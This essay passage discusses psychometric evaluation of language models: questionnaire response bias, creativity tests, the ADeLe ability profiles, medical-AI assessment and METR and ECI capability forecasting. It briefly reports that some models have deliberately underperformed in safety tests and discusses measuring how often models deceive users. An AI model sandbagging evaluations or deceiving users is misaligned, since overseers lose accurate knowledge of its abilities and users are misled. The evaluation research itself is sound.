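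The most damaging evidence comes from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), which compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Some items indicate a trait ("I worry about things") and others indicate its opposite ("I keep my cool"). Suppose a respondent averages 4 on both sets, on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait score is the midpoint of 3 plus half the difference between the two averages, so it is 3. Response bias is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint, so it is 1, which indicates a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

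Someone who is neurotic should score high on the first set and low on the second. For neuroticism, the average scores on the two sets correlate at −0.82 across people but at +0.68 across models. Under the study's assumptions, the share of the differences between respondents that is due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the shares are 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint, which counts against the alternative explanation that bias dominates their differences because training gave them all the same strong personality. The bias was weaker but still present in the ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude models, so the figures probably overstate the problem for leading systems.

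This bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. The models' answers were highly consistent when nearly all of a test's items were scored in the same direction, but consistency fell to about zero when the items were balanced between the two directions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found differences between models on 19 of 20 questionnaire dimensions. These may reflect response bias rather than personality, because each model's bias is also fairly stable.

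Good reliability doesn't guarantee predictive validity. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) assigned characters to 11 models and found that their Big Five answers were about as internally consistent as people's, but correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and morality, and found that scores did not match behaviour in practical tasks and sometimes ran opposite to it.

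The problem may lie more with questionnaires than with human constructs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for models that produced five stable factors distinct from the Big Five. Yet direct questions and scenario questions about the same dimension ranked the models in unrelated orders. By contrast, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that researchers who inferred models' values from free-form text largely recovered a structure known from human values. Replacing questions with tasks isn't enough by itself. Meyer and colleagues found at least as much bias when models chose between gambles, where a model may simply prefer the option labelled B.

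### The creativity study

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave human tests to models in *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans*. Stillwell is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The study is now dated, since the team collected the models' answers between April and June 2023. It compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and two Chinese models with 467 applicants to a master's programme in China, who took the tests as part of their admission. Five judges rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

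The 13 tasks covered three domains. Two tasks tested divergent thinking, for example by asking for ways to pick fruit from a tall tree on a desert island. Six tested social or scientific problem solving, and five tested creative writing, including an advert and stories based on emojis. Claude and GPT-4 ranked on average in the 52nd percentile of the applicants. The five models averaged the 59th percentile in problem solving and the 55th in divergent thinking, but only the 25th in creative writing.

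The team also asked how many people one model could match. They pooled ten answers from a model with answers from randomly chosen applicants, and found how many applicants it took for each side to supply half of the ten best answers. It took 8 to 10, depending on the model. Beyond ten answers, matching each additional person took roughly two more answers from the model, or about seven more in creative writing. The applicants had worked alone, so the result doesn't show how a model compares with a team that discusses its ideas.

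The study doesn't establish that the 13 tasks measure one construct in AI models. No applicant took all of them, because the team divided the tasks between two test forms that shared only the advert. The team fitted single-factor models only to the judges' detailed ratings within three of the writing tasks. These show that a story rated as original also tends to be rated as imaginative, but five AI models would be too few to test whether a system good at stories is also good at improving bicycles. The team also didn't report a check for differential item functioning, which Wang and colleagues, five of whom also worked on this study, had recommended a year earlier.

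The percentile is still meaningful as a description of the answers. Judges rated the best models' work about as highly as a typical applicant's, and this is true whether or not models and people share a trait called creativity. The objection applies when someone uses the 52nd percentile to predict how a model will do on a different creative task.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with Stillwell and Sun as corresponding authors, supersedes the earlier result. It compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams on six tasks. The AI teams' ideas scored 0.297 for creativity (novelty multiplied by usefulness) and the human teams' ideas scored 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. The AI teams' ideas were much more novel than the human teams' and about equally useful. Single models also beat the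 human teams.

The study also found that wide-ranging conversations led to creative ideas in both human and AI teams. Smooth transitions from one turn to the next went with more creative ideas in human teams but made no difference in AI teams. An evaluator therefore couldn't use smooth conversation as a sign of creativity in AI teams the way they could with human teams, much as with processing speed. Hu and colleagues also found that assigning characters to GPT-4.1 agents made their ideas less novel and more useful. This happened whether the agents had the same character or different ones, so the effect evidently doesn't come only from added variety.

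### Defining constructs by what tasks demand

ADeLe avoids the question of whether models have human traits. It defines an ability by the demands of the tasks a system can handle, regardless of how the system works internally. Its scores don't depend on the model's descriptions of itself or on weights estimated from people's answers.

This answers only part of the objection. Many of the dimensions still come from human psychology, and the levels depend on how few people would answer correctly, but a task that is easy for people may be hard for a model. Mitchell and a collaborator gave people and GPT models analogy puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. People solved these about as well as puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, while the models did substantially worse. A scale based on human difficulty would put both versions at about the same level. ADeLe's rating for atypicality might reflect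 the difference, but that rating doesn't measure an ability.

ADeLe makes this kind of mistake easier to find. If a rubric captures nothing that affects models' performance, their success won't fall as the level rises. Success does fall for most dimensions, but this is better evidence that the scale tracks difficulty than that it measures the ability it is named after. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that different benchmarks may agree simply because they all reflect how much computing power was used in training. A single rating of overall difficulty also predicted success on new benchmarks nearly as well as ADeLe's full set of ratings. The evidence that some demands make tasks harder for both people and models is therefore stronger than the evidence that models have 18 separate abilities matching the human names.

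Language models used as raters may also apply rubrics differently from people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that, on items about hate speech, models read the severe items more literally than people did and applied the overall label more broadly. GPT-4o rated ADeLe's items, and its high average agreement with human raters could hide a similar difference on particular rubrics. The same statistical methods could detect it if enough people rated the items independently.

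## What would the approach change in safety evaluation and forecasting?

### Hiring a medical AI

Stillwell and his co-authors have been most concrete about medicine. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) is a viewpoint article by eight authors, including Stillwell, and contains no new experiment. It describes an imaginary medical practice that is recruiting a junior doctor. One candidate, "Dr. A.I.", has excellent results in the United States licensing exam, and the practice must decide whether that is enough.

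In their main example, GPT-4 passed Japan's national medical licensing exam, but language models sometimes chose options that a doctor there must never choose. One such option was euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. An accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem, because a fatal choice lowers it no more than a harmless mistake does.

An evaluator could fix that fault by counting the prohibited choices separately, without a theory of constructs. The stronger argument for psychometrics is that the exam's predictive validity for people doesn't carry over to models. A human doctor who does well in the exam will usually do well at tasks outside it, but a model with the same mark may make mistakes that no such doctor would make. Stillwell wants evaluations that show "where the technology is reliable and where it is not", and he adds that "we still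 have a long way to go".

Sun and colleagues take the United Kingdom's assessment of medical students as a model. These students sit a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and also respond to scenarios from medical practice. For an AI system, the constructs might include reasoning, comprehension, and communication skills such as building a relationship with the patient and responding to emotions. Evaluators have already rated AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, on such skills. Patient actors held consultations with it, and specialists helped to rate its performance against rubrics drawn partly from the British criteria.

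Besides practical assessments like that one, Sun and colleagues recommend observational assessment, in which raters watch how a system behaves, and situational assessment, in which they put it in a particular predicament. To measure empathy, for example, they suggest having a chatbot talk to an actor pretending to have just received tragic news. A joke that might comfort someone in everyday life would be a serious error here, and an exam of medical knowledge would not reveal it.

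These formats have no answer key that could leak into training data. But their scores depend on human raters, so the evaluator has to check how well the raters agree. Even when raters agree that a chatbot is empathetic, its patients may fare no better. Sun and colleagues don't report a study linking such ratings to patients' outcomes.

They also describe how predictions could guide human oversight. At first, health professionals would check everything the system produces. Later they would reject output that will probably fail, accept output that will clearly succeed, and check only borderline cases.

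The stakes determine how certain a "clear" success must be. Suppose a doctor's check costs £20 and always catches an error, while an undetected error costs £2,000 on average. Skipping the check saves money only if the chance of an error is below 20/2,000, or 1%. ADeLe's predictions are off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks. That is accurate enough to find cases in which a system will often fail, but not to tell a 99% chance of success from a 96% chance. At 96%, skipping the check would cost £80 on average, four times as much as doing it.

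### Right once or right every time

Safety often depends on rare failures, which average ability predicts poorly. Two models can share an ADeLe ability score, the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time, and still differ greatly on easier tasks, because one model's success rate may fall more steeply as difficulty rises. Suppose two models have an ability of 4, and their chance of success on a level 2 task is 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (4 − 2))). A model with a slope of 1 fails about one such task in eight, while a model with a slope of 3 fails about one in 400, so a hospital would care about the slope at least as much as the ability.

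Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency directly in *Humanity's First Exam*. They call it reliability, by which they mean a property of the model, whereas reliability in psychometrics is a property of the measurement. Their 544 questions are easy for most people and come in families of four close variants. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

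The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Independent errors would explain some of this fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But the same five models succeeded at least once on every family, so they evidently had the abilities and didn't always use them.

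The exam probably exaggerates how inconsistent models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently. The results are good evidence that a high average can hide inconsistency, but weaker evidence of how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

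The exam's design is close to what Stillwell and his co-authors recommend. Ryan Burnell, who led the three-factor study of language models, co-wrote it. The team labelled the abilities behind a pilot set of 500 questions, grouped them into 23 narrow skills, and wrote new questions that each target only one, so a wrong answer indicates which skill is weak. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. ADeLe's first version would have missed this weakness because all its items are text.

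Proving consistency also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 representative tasks with no failures. Constructs can help the evaluator choose those tasks by identifying which demands are likely to cause trouble, but the evaluator still needs to run just as many.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A model that suggests euthanasia in Japan, where it is illegal, may lack knowledge of the law. If it has this knowledge and still makes the suggestion, the problem is its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. More medical training might correct the lack of knowledge without changing the propensities.

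ADeLe measures abilities, and none of its 18 rubrics covers a propensity. Ability scores still matter for safety, since a model can't carry out a cyberattack beyond its abilities, whatever its propensities. Demand ratings could also help evaluators interpret tests of dangerous abilities. A high score on a hacking test might mostly reflect knowledge of known attacks or the ability to plan and carry out a new one, and a developer would respond differently to each. ADeLe would first need rubrics for planning and acting over many steps.

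The ADeLe Team has invited other researchers to help develop propensity profiles, and suggests that the method could be useful for security auditing. Members of the project plan to measure deception and goal-directedness, and to study how both vary with the situation, such as when the stakes are high or objectives conflict. They also want to add self-control, the capacity to act on one's intentions despite competing motives. Self-control might help explain why jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, work on some models.

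The success curves won't transfer to propensities without changes. An evaluator could rate situations by how much a model would gain from deceiving the user, and plot how often it deceives at each level. The counterpart of an ability score would be the gain at which the model deceives half the time. That threshold is far too high to serve as a warning, since one deception in a thousand conversations may already be unacceptable. The evaluator would have to estimate the low end of the curve, where data are scarce because deception is rare. Questionnaires don't solve this problem, because models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour poorly.

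Ability tests also depend on the test-taker trying, but some models have deliberately underperformed in safety tests. A low score for a dangerous ability is therefore less informative than a high one.

### ADeLe scores over time

ADeLe has now produced ability profiles for 21 models, enough to look for trends. A 2026 analysis sorted the 18 dimensions into ten groups, averaged each model's scores within each group, and fitted a line through the models that set a record when they were released. The gains were close to linear in every group except "attention and scan", the ability to find particular information in a longer text.

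On the volume scale, each level above the lowest ones represents about ten times as much working time for a competent person as the level before it. A straight-line rise in a model's volume level therefore means exponential growth in the length of task it can handle.

To compare models with people, the analysis used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test, and pupils' success rates on them. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the best models overtook a 13- to 14-year-old in roughly the top fifth, in every group that allowed a comparison. By 2026, at least one model and the trend line had passed level 5 on every dimension.

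These trends come from 21 models, not including Anthropic's Claude, that answered questions in text without tools. Adding stronger models could only raise the record line. A more serious problem is that the battery has no items above level 5, so the newest scores, which matter most for a forecast, are the least certain.

Suppose a model solves 95% of the items at level 4 and 85% at level 5. Its success never falls to 50% within the battery, so the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the data. On the logistic scale, 95% is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and 85% is 1.73. The curve drops 1.21 per level and would reach 0, the 50% point, at about level 6.4. If the model had solved 88% of the level-5 items, the estimate would be 7.1, and with 82% it would be 6.1. A difference of six percentage points therefore shifts the ability estimate by a whole level, which on the volume scale is a factor of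 ten in working time.

Faulty items make this worse. If the answer key is wrong for one in ten level-5 items, a perfect model scores about 90%, and its estimated ability depends on the errors in the test. With items at levels 6 to 8, the same faults would matter less, because the evaluator could see the level at which the model's success rate actually drops.

The scales could be extended to higher levels. With each level, the group needed to find one person who can solve the task grows about tenfold, so level 6 would take about a million people. By level 10 the group would have to be larger than the world's population, and the comparison with people would become hypothetical. Long before that, someone would have to write rubrics for the new levels and find tasks with answers that can be checked.

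The linear fit also can't show whether progress is speeding up, because a straight line has only one slope. A forecaster would want to fit the line to older models and see how well it predicts newer ones, preferably using items hard enough to measure the newer models.

### One number or eighteen

The best-known alternatives reduce capability to a single number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing successfully. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

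The ADeLe Team considers both the time horizon and the ECI too narrow. It points out that the time horizon resembles ADeLe's volume dimension, which the team had published a few weeks earlier, and argues that a single dimension explains and predicts less than many do. It also objects that the ECI, like other scores from standard item response theory, changes depending on which models and benchmarks are included.

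METR's own data support part of this criticism. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone can't explain this split. The time horizon predicts the overall success rate, but someone choosing which tasks to delegate needs to know what the failed ones have in common.

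The ECI hides similar differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra sets a record of 170 on an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software index. A company buying a model to write code would choose the wrong one if it followed the overall score.

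There is still a good case for using one number. It is easy to understand, and it pools evidence that would be thin if spread over 18 scales. It also reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a trend. If an analyst tested 18 independent trends for a change of pace, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The success of a single difficulty rating on new benchmarks also suggests that abilities tend to rise together.

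A single scale has already proved useful for judging the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The pace of progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled. An ability profile could show where the gains occurred, but answering METR's question required an overall rate.

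Both measures have changed in 2026. Epoch AI has moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which Barry says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top place in October. They put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above the figure in Lee's comparison. That difference is as large as the gaps between leading models, so small leads on the index deserve little weight.

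METR's task suite had the same ceiling problem as ADeLe. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured how long humans needed for only five of those. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

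On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lags behind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for checkable tasks would not have shown this gap.

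Forecasters can trust the growth rate of METR's time horizons more than the claim that a model has reached a particular number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

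Even a steady trend in time horizons may not reflect equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses item response theory to compare human times on METR's 228 tasks with the tasks' difficulty for 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This psychometric check of construct validity improves the single number but doesn't replace it with a profile.

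Predicting real work is harder for either approach. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most jobs. ADeLe's items come from benchmarks and are even tidier, so its 18 dimensions don't remove this difficulty.

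The ADeLe Team bases its claim of better prediction on questions answered in text, not on the long tasks that METR gives to agents. A fair comparison would require rating METR's tasks on ADeLe's dimensions, with added rubrics for planning and tool use, and then predicting the results of models left out of the fitting. If researchers could use the ratings to predict which two-hour tasks GPT-5 always fails, the ratings would add information that the time horizon lacks.
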